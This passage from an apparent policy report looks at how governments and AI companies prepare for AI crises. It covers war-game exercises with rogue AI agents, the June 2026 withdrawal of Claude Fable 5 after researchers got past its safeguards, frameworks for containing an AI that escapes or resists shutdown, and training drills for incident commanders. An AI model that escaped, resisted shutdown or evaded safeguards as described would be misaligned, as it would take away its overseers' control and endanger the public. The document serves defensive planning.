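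In the first half, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Other countries reported similar attacks, and nobody knew who was responsible. What the players wanted to do about China depended on whom they suspected:

| Suspected attacker | Favoured approach to China |
|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and move first in places such as the Taiwan Strait |
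| Terrorists | Bring China into a broad international coalition |
| A rogue AI agent | Work with China immediately to lock down networks |

A government can't mobilise against China while asking for its help. A company can usually cut off a misbehaving agent without knowing why it misbehaved, but these players thought the wrong diagnosis could start a war or drive away their most important partner.

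They did find some steps worth taking whoever was responsible, which they called "no-regret" options. These included strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and drones. Like a reactor's symptom-based procedures, these steps don't depend on a diagnosis. They can still do harm, though, since isolating a data centre also cuts off its customers. The players also didn't know which systems most needed disconnecting, and in every run they questioned whether the government could carry out a large shutdown.

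Fear of further attacks made them favour more aggressive action. Officials may therefore be most willing to retaliate in the first days, when they know least about who is responsible.

In the second half, set a week later, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack and were spreading around the world for unknown reasons. Every group wanted to strike back at the agents but was unsure how. Every group also wanted a private line to China that the two governments had set up beforehand. In one run, players realised that the agents had probably compromised the communications needed to organise a response. Some players thought civilians should help by destroying dangerous machines, while others feared that vigilantes would wreck equipment the country needed.

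The exercise was easier than a real crisis in one important way, because the players eventually got a definite answer about who was responsible. Nobody played the Chinese government, so the exercise can't show whether Beijing would have believed an American claim that a rogue AI was to blame. RAND chose the scenario to study loss of control, so the exercise isn't evidence of how likely that is.

RAND has continued the series. Girven counts 52 runs of nine scenarios in about a year. In another report called *Infinite Potential*, Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) describe ten runs, with 119 participants, of a scenario in which an AI-generated virus is accidentally released and causes a pandemic. Canada's Privy Council Office co-hosted a day of scenarios in 2025. CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios* later urged governments to start work on the most challenging scenarios immediately.

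### The withdrawal of June 2026

On June 12, 2026, the US government faced a real decision on contested evidence. Three days earlier, Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model that is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic opened Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards and offered Mythos 5, which had fewer, only to selected partners for defensive security work.

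The Commerce Department's order arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It barred all foreign nationals from both models, wherever they lived, including those who worked for Anthropic. Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Spencer Fane. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

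The order didn't give specific reasons. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces it to a report by Amazon researchers, who had got past Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify software flaws. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic then gave the same task to eight other models, and all of them, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

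If that is right, the withdrawal prevented very little harm. The benefit of withdrawing Fable 5 (B in the earlier formula) includes only the harm attackers could do with it but not with another model. If B is close to zero, a withdrawal isn't worthwhile, however likely somebody is to misuse the model.

Anthropic was testing its own product, with a lot of money at stake, but it had outside support. The Miami Herald reports that more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter backing the company. Anthropic also says that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's own testing body, agreed that Fable 5's safeguards were "extraordinarily strong".

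The government's case is harder to assess because officials have said little about it. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told Congress in July that the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks". According to S&P Global (2026), he wouldn't confirm or deny a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House first. He said other agencies hadn't reviewed the order and didn't need to.

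The argument for acting quickly was reasonable. If researchers could find one gap within three days, they might soon find a much bigger one, and the government could reverse a withdrawal but not an attack. But trying the same task on older models would have been quick and could have changed the decision. Anthropic promised more details within 24 hours, so waiting a day made sense unless attackers were likely to do serious damage in that time with something only Fable 5 could offer. Although the Amazon report was about Fable 5's safeguards, the order also covered Mythos 5, which took a tool away from people who were using it to fix flaws.

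In practice, the order's ban on foreigners became a ban on everyone. Nothing published shows whether officials expected this. A government that wants a partial measure should first ask the company whether it can apply one.

The government restored access more carefully. On June 26 it let more than 100 US companies and agencies use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 came back the next day. By then Anthropic had added a filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also refused more harmless requests. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) describes the result as an uneasy truce, in which Anthropic agreed to let the government test future models before their release.

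Anthropic blames part of the trouble on the lack of an agreed way to score how serious such a bypass is. It is drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google, based on how far the bypass takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much skill it needs and how easily others could find it. Knowing the first of these would probably have settled the June dispute.

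### Plans for loss of control

The June order worked because Anthropic still controlled its models and could switch them off. If copies of a model were running on rented computers in several countries, a government might have nobody to send such an order to.

In a RAND study, Somani and colleagues divide the response to a loss of control into detection, escalation and containment, and find gaps in all three. Experts disagree about which abilities would let an AI system escape and what the best warning signs are. Governments rely heavily on developers' own tests and monitoring, although a model may behave differently once people are using it. There is no clear threshold for starting an emergency response. Firewalls and other ordinary security tools may fail, particularly if the system gains control of substantial resources before anyone notices.

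One proposal is that governments and developers should agree on a definition and on criteria for detection. Governments should also track computing resources, consider mandatory reporting and protect employees who raise concerns. Developers should write and rehearse escalation procedures, and prepare containment measures that work quickly and can adapt to events.

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, also start from the missing definition. They worry that without one, officials will cry wolf over minor events and miss early signs of serious ones. They took 12 scenarios from published work and plotted each by its severity (how many people it affects and how badly) and its persistence (how hard the harm is to interrupt). This gave them three degrees:

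- **Deviation.** The event causes some harm or inconvenience but is fairly easy to contain.
- **Bounded loss of control.** The event causes great damage and is difficult, but possible, to contain.
- **Strict loss of control.** The harm is as severe as possible and permanent, as in human extinction.

The Hugging Face attack would probably count as a deviation. The scale is rough, partly because Stix and colleagues used economic damage as a stand-in for both severity and persistence, which makes the two hard to tell apart. They mainly recommend prevention, by limiting where an AI system works, what it can reach and what it has permission to do, since nobody yet understands its abilities and tendencies well enough to rely on them.

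In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) focuses mainly on what to do once prevention has failed. He considers only catastrophes and first asks whether regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. If it would be impossible, no response plan will help, so the work has to be done beforehand. For example, engineers could give power stations physical shutdown controls that no software can override, which might make regaining control possible, though still costly.

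He splits the costly cases by cause. In an accidental loss of control, such as trading agents interacting too fast for people to supervise, nothing is trying to defeat the response. He recommends automatic circuit-breakers for these cases, like the rules that halt a stock market after a steep fall. For adversarial cases, in which the AI system works against the people trying to stop it, he wants measures that officials authorise step by step, from closer monitoring to shutting down networks and, in the worst case, power supplies. Responders must also remove the threat before they relax containment, or they will face the same problem again, as OpenAI did after its July restart.

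This makes sense if officials know which kind of case they have, but Gruetzemacher leaves detection and verification out of his framework. Anthropic needed weeks to work out how far its models were at fault in three incidents, even with full access to the models and their records. A government would have less access and less time. It would probably have to start with steps that suit both kinds of case, such as isolating the affected computers, and hold back more destructive measures until it had evidence that the system was resisting.

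In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) object to building plans around predicted threats. Britain ranked pandemic influenza as its top risk from 2008 to 2020, but it didn't plan for a virus that people could spread without symptoms. British planners also exclude risks that lie more than two years ahead or that they rate below a 1-in-100,000 chance a year, which leaves out many of the unfamiliar risks that advanced AI may pose.

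Their alternative is to ask what a government must be able to do across many different futures. Suppose an unreleased model copies itself to rented cloud computers. Planners don't need to know how likely that is to ask who would detect it, which agency would take charge and what legal powers it would need. The method has three steps:

1. **Collect varied scenarios.** Planners choose three yes-or-no features, such as whether somebody intended the harm, and find a scenario for each of the eight combinations. They repeat this for loss of control, concentration of power, biological attacks and cyberattacks.
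2. **Rate each capability in each scenario.** They ask whether it applies, whether the government could use it in time and whether anything could replace it. They then score how well it would work and how much harm it would do to others.
3. **Apply a decision rule.** A cautious government might choose capabilities that help in many scenarios and rarely backfire, while another might prepare only for the worst cases.

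In a small trial, most rules ranked capabilities similarly, with mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries near the top. The order changed when Mengesha and colleagues counted only capabilities that would decide the outcome. Containing systems already in use then qualified in 32% of scenarios and mobilising institutions in only 4%, so coordination seems useful in nearly all of them but rarely enough on its own.

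The researchers also found that some loss-of-control scenarios needed up to 12 of the 13 capabilities they rated, with no substitutes, so a single gap could ruin the response. These results are very tentative because the researchers rated only 13 of 65 capabilities themselves, each no more than twice.

These plans differ most on thresholds. Somani and colleagues think governments need clear thresholds before they can respond, whereas Mengesha and colleagues fear that arguments over where a threshold lies, or whether a system has crossed it, will prevent any response. A government can train a team and give it legal powers without settling that disagreement, which is a good reason to do those things first. But an official must still decide when to send the team in, and without agreed criteria may wait too long or, as perhaps happened in June, act too soon.

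### When the countermeasure does the damage

The strongest measures are the least reliable. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three that the United States could in theory use alone, at short notice and worldwide. All three are responses to a rogue AI that threatens humanity or the survival of the government.

| Measure | Doubts about whether it would work | Harm it could do |
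|---|---|---|
| Disabling electronics with nuclear explosions high above the Earth | Nobody can know how much equipment would survive | Wrecks power grids, and other countries could mistake it for a nuclear attack |
| Shutting down the Internet | The network has too many alternative routes for a complete shutdown | Cuts off services that society depends on |
| Releasing a specialised AI to hunt the rogue one | Nobody has shown that it could beat a sophisticated opponent | People could lose control of the hunter too |

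Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to offer a reliable solution. Some could even help the AI, since people would need computers and electricity to fight it. An AI with protected machines and backups might recover from a blackout sooner than people did.

A measure that may not work needs a higher action threshold. Suppose a catastrophe would cost L, a countermeasure has a chance e of preventing it, and the countermeasure costs C whether or not it works. If p is the probability that the threat is real, acting is better than not acting only when:

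p × e × L > C

In an invented example, a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion and a shutdown would cost $400 billion. If the shutdown were certain to work, officials should order it once p, the probability of catastrophe without a shutdown, exceeded 4%. If the shutdown had only a 20% chance of working, that threshold would rise to 20%.

The formula also shows why Gruetzemacher, who reviewed Vermeer's paper before publication, strongly emphasizes resilience. If stored food, medicines and backup power halved the harm from the shutdown, the threshold would fall from 20% to 10%, and officials could act on weaker evidence. These supplies would also help in an ordinary blackout. Vermeer instead concludes from the lack of good countermeasures that preventing such a crisis matters most.

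### Agreements and channels

Governments can settle some questions in advance. Chatham House recommends drafting agreements before a crisis and keeping them ready, and cites an American-led plan to phase out hydrofluorocarbons, a group of chemicals used in cooling. Officials had a full draft years before countries adopted it in 2016, so they could move fairly quickly once the politics changed. Such a draft needs a fixed core, parts that officials can adapt to the crisis, and an existing body to enforce it.

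Some arrangements don't need a treaty. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators, could extend its crisis procedures to shocks involving AI. Allied countries could form rapid-response teams from their AI safety institutes, whose staff already test models together. Chatham House also wants countries to investigate and announce the source of an attack jointly. This would help with the problem RAND's players faced, although the long dispute over the origin of COVID-19 suggests that not everyone will accept the answer.

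Governments that distrust each other need a direct line. Washington and Moscow set one up after the Cuban missile crisis. In September 2026, after a summit, the US announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios. The players in RAND's exercise had wanted something similar a year earlier.

A government may not believe a warning even if there is a channel to deliver it. If Washington told Beijing that an escaped American model was attacking Chinese power stations, Beijing might suspect a cover story. The warning would be more convincing if it included details that Chinese engineers could check for themselves, such as the addresses of the machines the model was using. The two governments could agree beforehand on what a warning should contain and practise by sending one about a minor incident.

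Governments would also need to describe severity the same way. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) explains that China's national emergency plan has listed AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases since February 2025. Separate Chinese guidelines for generative AI sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity. The American guidance of October 2026 leaves severity scoring to future work, so an American official might not know how worried a Chinese counterpart was by a "level two" incident. The Chinese rules aren't a complete model either. Zhang and colleagues find that they mostly cover harmful content and ordinary security problems rather than catastrophes.

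### Does the planning overstate the threat?

A sceptic can fairly object that this planning is for something that hasn't happened. In the incidents of 2026 that companies have described in detail, they regained control within days or weeks, with bearable damage. The choice of scenarios can also skew planning. Mengesha and colleagues note that 12 of the 15 scenarios the US government once used for national planning involved terrorism, which skewed its list of capabilities. Exercises about rogue AI could easily do the same, and officials who have rehearsed for rogue AI may be too quick to see it in an ordinary cyberattack.

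This is a good argument against plans that work only for a rogue AI. It is a much weaker argument against backup power, secure communications or a team that can analyse an attack quickly, because these would also help against human attackers.

There is more evidence for the worry about emergency powers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* says the Commerce Department has often used private letters to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China, but never as broadly as in this directive. Experts quoted by the Miami Herald doubted that export rules cover people who use a model remotely. Rozenshtein, a law professor, called the order "standardless". The power has also outlasted the dispute. Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the voluntary process for sharing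 new models. In August, the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argued that the process was voluntary in name only.

Shutdown switches carry a similar risk, because whoever controls one, including a hacker who steals access, can turn off other people's property. In two of RAND's exercises, players discussed building these switches into large numbers of connected machines but worried about security and civil rights. Mengesha and colleagues list concentration of power among the threats a government should plan for, and one of their decision rules rejects any capability that endangers third parties.

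But governments can use emergency powers even when they haven't planned for a crisis. Saif Khan, a former Biden administration adviser quoted by PYMNTS, thought the June order was an overreaction and blamed officials for doing "no preparatory work" and hiring no experts. If he is right, better planning would have made the government less heavy-handed.

Chatham House wants emergency powers to apply only under conditions set in advance, with limits that courts can enforce and strict transparency rules. An expiry date would also help. For example, officials could order a model withdrawn immediately, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless they showed their evidence to a judge.

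## Which skills can be trained, and do exercises help?

Governments and companies need people who can carry out their crisis plans. Lamb, Greatbatch and colleagues, in *The Five Non-Negotiables of Command Decision-Making*, argue that public inquiries blame failed emergency responses more on poor command decisions under pressure than on technical limits. The people who run inquiries may overstate the role of poor decisions because they know how each case ended, but it is still worth asking whether training helps commanders decide better.

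### The skills that observers rate

Airlines and fire services both use behavioural marker systems, which list observable actions that show how well somebody is using a skill. NOTECHS, short for "non-technical skills", came out of European research in the late 1990s and covers airline pilots. Cardiff University's *THe INcident Command Skills (THINCS) system* (2020) covers incident commanders in the UK fire service. The two systems overlap a good deal:

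| Skill | NOTECHS | THINCS |
|---|---|---|
| Situation assessment | Yes | Yes |
| Decision-making | Yes | Yes, together with planning |
| Leadership | Yes | Yes |
| Teamwork | Yes | Yes |
| Communication | Only as part of the other skills | Yes |
| Coping with stress and fatigue | No, because observers can rarely see it | Yes |

THINCS divides its six skills into 20 smaller ones and gives examples of good and poor practice. Under leadership, for instance, a good commander sets clear objectives with realistic deadlines, while a poor one is surprised by what people do on their own. An observer takes notes during an exercise or a real incident, reviews them, rates the skills and gives the commander feedback. At an AI company's drill, the observer might note whether the commander had said what would make them stop the run.

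The scores mean little if another observer would have given different ones. In a test of NOTECHS that Rhona Flin and colleagues described in 2003, about 100 airline instructors rated filmed simulator flights. On average, their ratings differed from the experts' by less than one point on a five-point scale, though one point can separate "poor" from "acceptable".

The evidence for other systems is weaker. A seven-month evaluation found THINCS "satisfactorily reliable over time", but this doesn't show that two observers would agree about the same commander. *Beyond reliability* reports that in healthcare, agreement between observers is generally poor and their training varies. Simple percentages can also overstate agreement, because two observers who each passed 80% of commanders at random would still agree 68% of the time.

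Even consistent scores may not predict how somebody will perform in an emergency. *Systematic incident command training and organisational competence* used 1,261 formal assessments to identify behaviours that influenced how fire commanders were rated. The findings can help a fire service decide what to teach next, but they show what impresses assessors, which may differ from what works at a fire. An AI company could reasonably use ratings to give feedback after a drill, but it shouldn't use them to decide who may command until it has checked that observers who score separately usually agree.

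### Training methods compared

Researchers often report the effect of training as d, which is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how much individual scores vary). By convention, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

| Method | What improved | Size of the effect | Measured in real emergencies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking three questions before acting | Planning before acting | d = 1.62, 2.82 and 1.87 | No, only in staged incidents |
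| Comparing choices with experts' | Agreement with the experts | About 28% | No |
| Stress-exposure training | Performance under stress | d of about 0.6 | Mostly not |
| Debriefs | Performance of the task | d = 0.67 | Six samples came from real settings, not necessarily emergencies |

The methods can't be ranked by these figures, because each figure measures something different. It is much easier for training to change a habit an hour later than to improve someone's work months later.

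The three questions come from Cohen-Hatton and Honey (2015), in *Goal-Oriented Training Affects Decision-Making Processes in Virtual and Simulated Fire and Rescue*. The helmet-camera study had found that commanders usually went straight from assessing a scene to acting. Cohen-Hatton and Honey wanted them to check an action before ordering it by asking:

1. Why am I doing this?
2. What do I expect to happen?
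3. Are the benefits worth the risks?

The researchers randomly assigned experienced UK commanders to an hour of either this training or standard training. Both groups watched 11 short clips of a water rescue and said after each one what they would do next. The commanders who had learned the questions had to use them in their answers.

The researchers then ran three experiments. In the first, 46 commanders handled a house fire, a road accident and a skip fire in virtual reality. In the second, ten commanders faced the same incidents on a training ground with real crews. In the third, 24 commanders drove to a building the researchers had set on fire. In all three, commanders with standard training usually went straight from assessment to action, while those who had learned the questions did so much less often. If the scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 1.62 means that the average commander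 who had learned the questions went straight to action less often than about 95% of those with standard training.

The trained commanders also talked more about how the incident might develop. At the burning building, they each did this about five times on average, compared with about once in the standard group. They weren't significantly slower to react to unexpected events. They took about a second longer at the burning building, but that could have been chance, and a second matters little when deciding whether to stop a test.

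The training may have changed what commanders said more than what they thought. They had just practised answering the questions aloud, and the researchers could only classify planning they could see or hear. Spoken plans are still useful, which is why airline captains state theirs aloud. But the study didn't measure whether decisions improved, whether crews understood them better or whether the habit lasted beyond that day. Commanders also took up the third question less than the others. Those who had learned it weighed benefits against risks only about twice each in every experiment.

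### Learning from experts' choices

Some decision games let trainees compare their choices with experts'. In ShadowBox, which the New York fire officer Neil Hintze devised and Gary Klein developed further, trainees read a scenario that stops at several decision points. At each one they rank the possible actions or the most important cues and write down their reasons. They then see how a panel of experts ranked the same list and why. Klein and Joseph Borders reported in 2016 that half a day of this training increased US service members' agreement with the experts by about 28%.

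Agreement with experts is useful only if the experts agree with each other and are right. In *Fireground Decision-making*, Carrigan showed typical fire scenarios to senior officers in New Hampshire, who largely agreed on the cues, the goals and what to do. That gives trainers something consistent to teach. Carrigan also cites an experiment in which college baseball players who practised recognising pitches on video improved their batting averages more than players who had extra batting practice. Recognition training can therefore improve real performance, at least in a sport where the same kinds of pitch recur.

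An AI company would struggle to find a panel of experts, since few people have handled more than one or two control incidents. It could use past cases instead. Trainees could read what OpenAI's on-call staff knew on June 27, decide whether to stop the test, and only then learn that the agents were already administrators of Artifactory. The company should include alerts that turned out to be harmless, or trainees will learn to stop every time.

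### Practising under stress

Stress-exposure training teaches people how stress affects them and how to cope with it, then has them practise under gradually increasing pressure. In 1996 Teri Saunders and colleagues combined 37 studies, with 1,837 participants in total, of a closely related method called stress inoculation training. The training reduced anxiety and improved performance under stress (r = 0.30, or a d of about 0.6). Many of these studies dealt with problems such as exam nerves, so the result may not apply fully to commanders. In a 2001 laboratory experiment by James Driskell, Joan Johnston and Eduardo Salas, the benefit carried over to a new source of stress and a new task, which is more encouraging for people who face unfamiliar incidents.

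Cardiff University's guide reports that UK fire services give commanders the most training in decision-making and the least in managing stress and fatigue. AI companies could cheaply correct the same imbalance by holding some drills at 3 a.m., since a real alert may well come at that hour.

### Debriefs

Of these methods, debriefs have the broadest evidence. *Do Team and Individual Debriefs Enhance Performance?* (Tannenbaum and Cerasoli, 2013) combined 46 samples that compared performance with and without a debrief. A discussion counted as a debrief only if participants worked out lessons for themselves, talked about specific events, drew on more than one source of information and aimed to improve rather than to judge. An interview by company lawyers or a lecture from a manager wouldn't count.

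The average effect was 0.67, or 0.54 without three unusually large results. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli describe this as an improvement of 20% to 25%. Their percentages match a rise in rank, not a 25% gain in speed or a 25% drop in mistakes. Someone who would have been average without a debrief would, after having one, do better than about 75% of the people who didn't.

Simulations supplied 40 of the 46 samples. The other six, from real settings, had a somewhat smaller average effect (0.56). Many studies didn't assign people at random, so better teams may have been more likely to hold debriefs. The Australian Catholic University (ACU) rates the quality of the evidence as modest, and rates a later analysis of 61 studies lower still.

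Even so, a typical debrief took about 18 minutes, so a small benefit would make it worthwhile. An impartial facilitator may help. Debriefs with one had an average effect of 0.75, compared with 0.25 for those without, but the second figure comes from only two samples. Videos and other aids made little difference.

### Do tabletop exercises build false confidence?

In a tabletop exercise, the people who would respond to a crisis talk through a fictional one. It costs little and can include senior managers who wouldn't spend a day in a simulator, but there is little evidence that it improves decisions. *Training to improve emergency management decision-making* (2024) reviewed 95 papers and found few evaluations of any kind of exercise. Most of those recorded only whether participants liked the exercise.

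People can enjoy an exercise without learning much from it. Carrigan reports that trainee fire officers often named the simulator as their favourite part of a course, but instructors doubted that two or three turns each made them any better. Researchers evaluated 19 large Swedish exercises involving police, ambulance and fire crews, and many of the participants they interviewed said they had learned little.

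Sceptics think a tabletop exercise can do harm as well as waste time. According to the 2024 review, practice "may merely make the imperfect permanent". In a discussion, somebody can say "we revoke the agents' access" and everyone moves on as if it had worked, but in July 2026 OpenAI's responders took five and a half hours to begin stopping the test. Organisers may also steer participants towards the plan's answers, so that the exercise goes smoothly and managers conclude that the plan works.

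A good exercise can reveal that people aren't ready. In 2016 British officials rehearsed a severe flu pandemic in Exercise Cygnus and concluded that the country's plans and resources couldn't cope with one. The warning was accurate, but they hadn't carried out most of the exercise's 22 recommendations when COVID-19 arrived. An AI company should therefore assign each problem found in a drill to a named person with a deadline, and rerun the relevant part of the drill once that person says the problem is fixed.

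A company can also measure false confidence directly. MOREnet, which provides internet services to schools and libraries in Missouri, suggests having participants carry out some of the response steps instead of only describing them. Each manager could write down how long they expect it to take to stop every copy of an agent, and staff could then try it on a practice system. If the managers expected ten minutes and it takes two hours, they have good reason to be less confident.

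### An exercise that tests judgement

The 2024 review passes on lessons from 31 American tabletop exercises about public health. Organisers should build an exercise around a difficult problem rather than a dramatic story, keep the group small, and force participants to make particular decisions by particular times. For an AI company, the problem might be whether to stop a test on weak evidence. The following invented exercise would take about an hour:

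| Minute | What participants learn | Why it is difficult |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A monitor reports unusual network traffic from a hacking test | The traffic could be part of the test or an escape |
| 8 | The researcher in charge says it is normal and that stopping would waste two days | The researcher knows the most but also wants the test to finish |
| 15 | Another company reports strange logins, but only to the person playing the press officer | The team has the fact only if that person passes it on |
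| 25 | An engineer finds no sign of an escape in the logs | The logs turn out to have a three-hour gap, if anybody asks |
| 35 | A manager wants a decision within five minutes | The team has to choose before it can fill the gap |

Cohen-Hatton and Honey's experiments offer a good model for controlling what participants know. Each role player had a script and answered "I don't know" to any question it didn't cover. New information arrived every minute or two. Most of it was typical of the type of incident being simulated, but a couple of details were surprising.

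The team must be able to stop the test at any point, and stopping must change what happens next. If the script keeps the agents going until minute 40 whatever the team decides, participants will soon realise that their decisions don't matter. The organisers need a second set of events for a team that stops early, such as complaints from researchers, missing evidence and pressure to restart. MOREnet suggests rolling dice to decide whether an action works and which key people are on holiday.

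Before each exercise, the organisers should also decide at random whether the emergency will be real or a false alarm. If the emergency is always real, a team can get full marks by stopping at once, without using any judgement. Real emergencies would still be far more common in exercises than at work, so the organisers should tell participants roughly how often alerts at work turn out to be false.

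The exercise also needs a record of what people believed and when, because they will remember their early doubts differently once they know the answer. *Offence or Defence?* describes a simulated terrorist attack in which 13 teams, made up of 50 British emergency commanders, kept decision logs time-stamped by computer. In the AI exercise, participants could stop every ten minutes and privately write down how likely they think an escape is, what they would do now and what would change their mind.

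In the debrief, people can use these notes to separate good decisions from lucky ones. Suppose somebody wrote that there was a 10% chance of an escape but wanted to let the test run. With the losses assumed in the earlier example, the threshold for stopping was about 1%. The person may disagree with those assumed losses, or may have been waiting for more certainty than the decision needed. Finding out which is useful even if the alarm was false. The notes may also show that a participant was worried from the start but never said so.

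After the debrief, the team should run the scenario again. After their disappointing results, the Swedish researchers redesigned their exercises so that crews ran a scenario, discussed what they could have done differently and then repeated it. Participants rated the new format well, though this again measures only their opinions. To test judgement, the organisers should change some facts in the second run, since everybody now knows about the gap in the logs.

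### What AI companies have rehearsed

The rehearsals that AI companies' leaders are known to have held are mostly not about making decisions under uncertainty. Curi (2026) reports in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* that top executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies have been privately working through how the public and politicians would react to an AI catastrophe. The executives expect the catastrophe to be a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet or even power and water. Many people in the industry told Curi that they expected a major event within six to 12 months.

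The planners assume Democrats would move quickly to shut AI down but would run into practical problems, such as the many powerful models anyone can already download. They respond mainly by trying to educate members of Congress. The executives know regulation has little chance of passing now and want to shape the laws politicians will turn to after a disaster.

OpenAI told Curi that its teams prepare by working through a range of scenarios, and that it doesn't treat them as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment. Both companies may also rehearse stopping a system, but Curi's report describes no such drill and gives no results. Planning for the political aftermath is sensible for a company that expects a disaster, but it won't help an engineer decide whether to stop a test.

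Public results from other AI drills contain little evidence of how well people decide. In 2024 CISA held two tabletop exercises on AI security incidents with companies and other agencies. These led to an information-sharing guide, published in January 2025, which covers what companies should report and to whom but doesn't include scores for the participants' decisions. RAND recorded what players wanted to do in its exercises for governments, but nobody could check whether those actions would have worked.

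AI companies could publish more without revealing their weaknesses to attackers. A good start would be to report, for each drill, how long staff took to get from the first alert to a complete stop and how long their managers had expected it to take.
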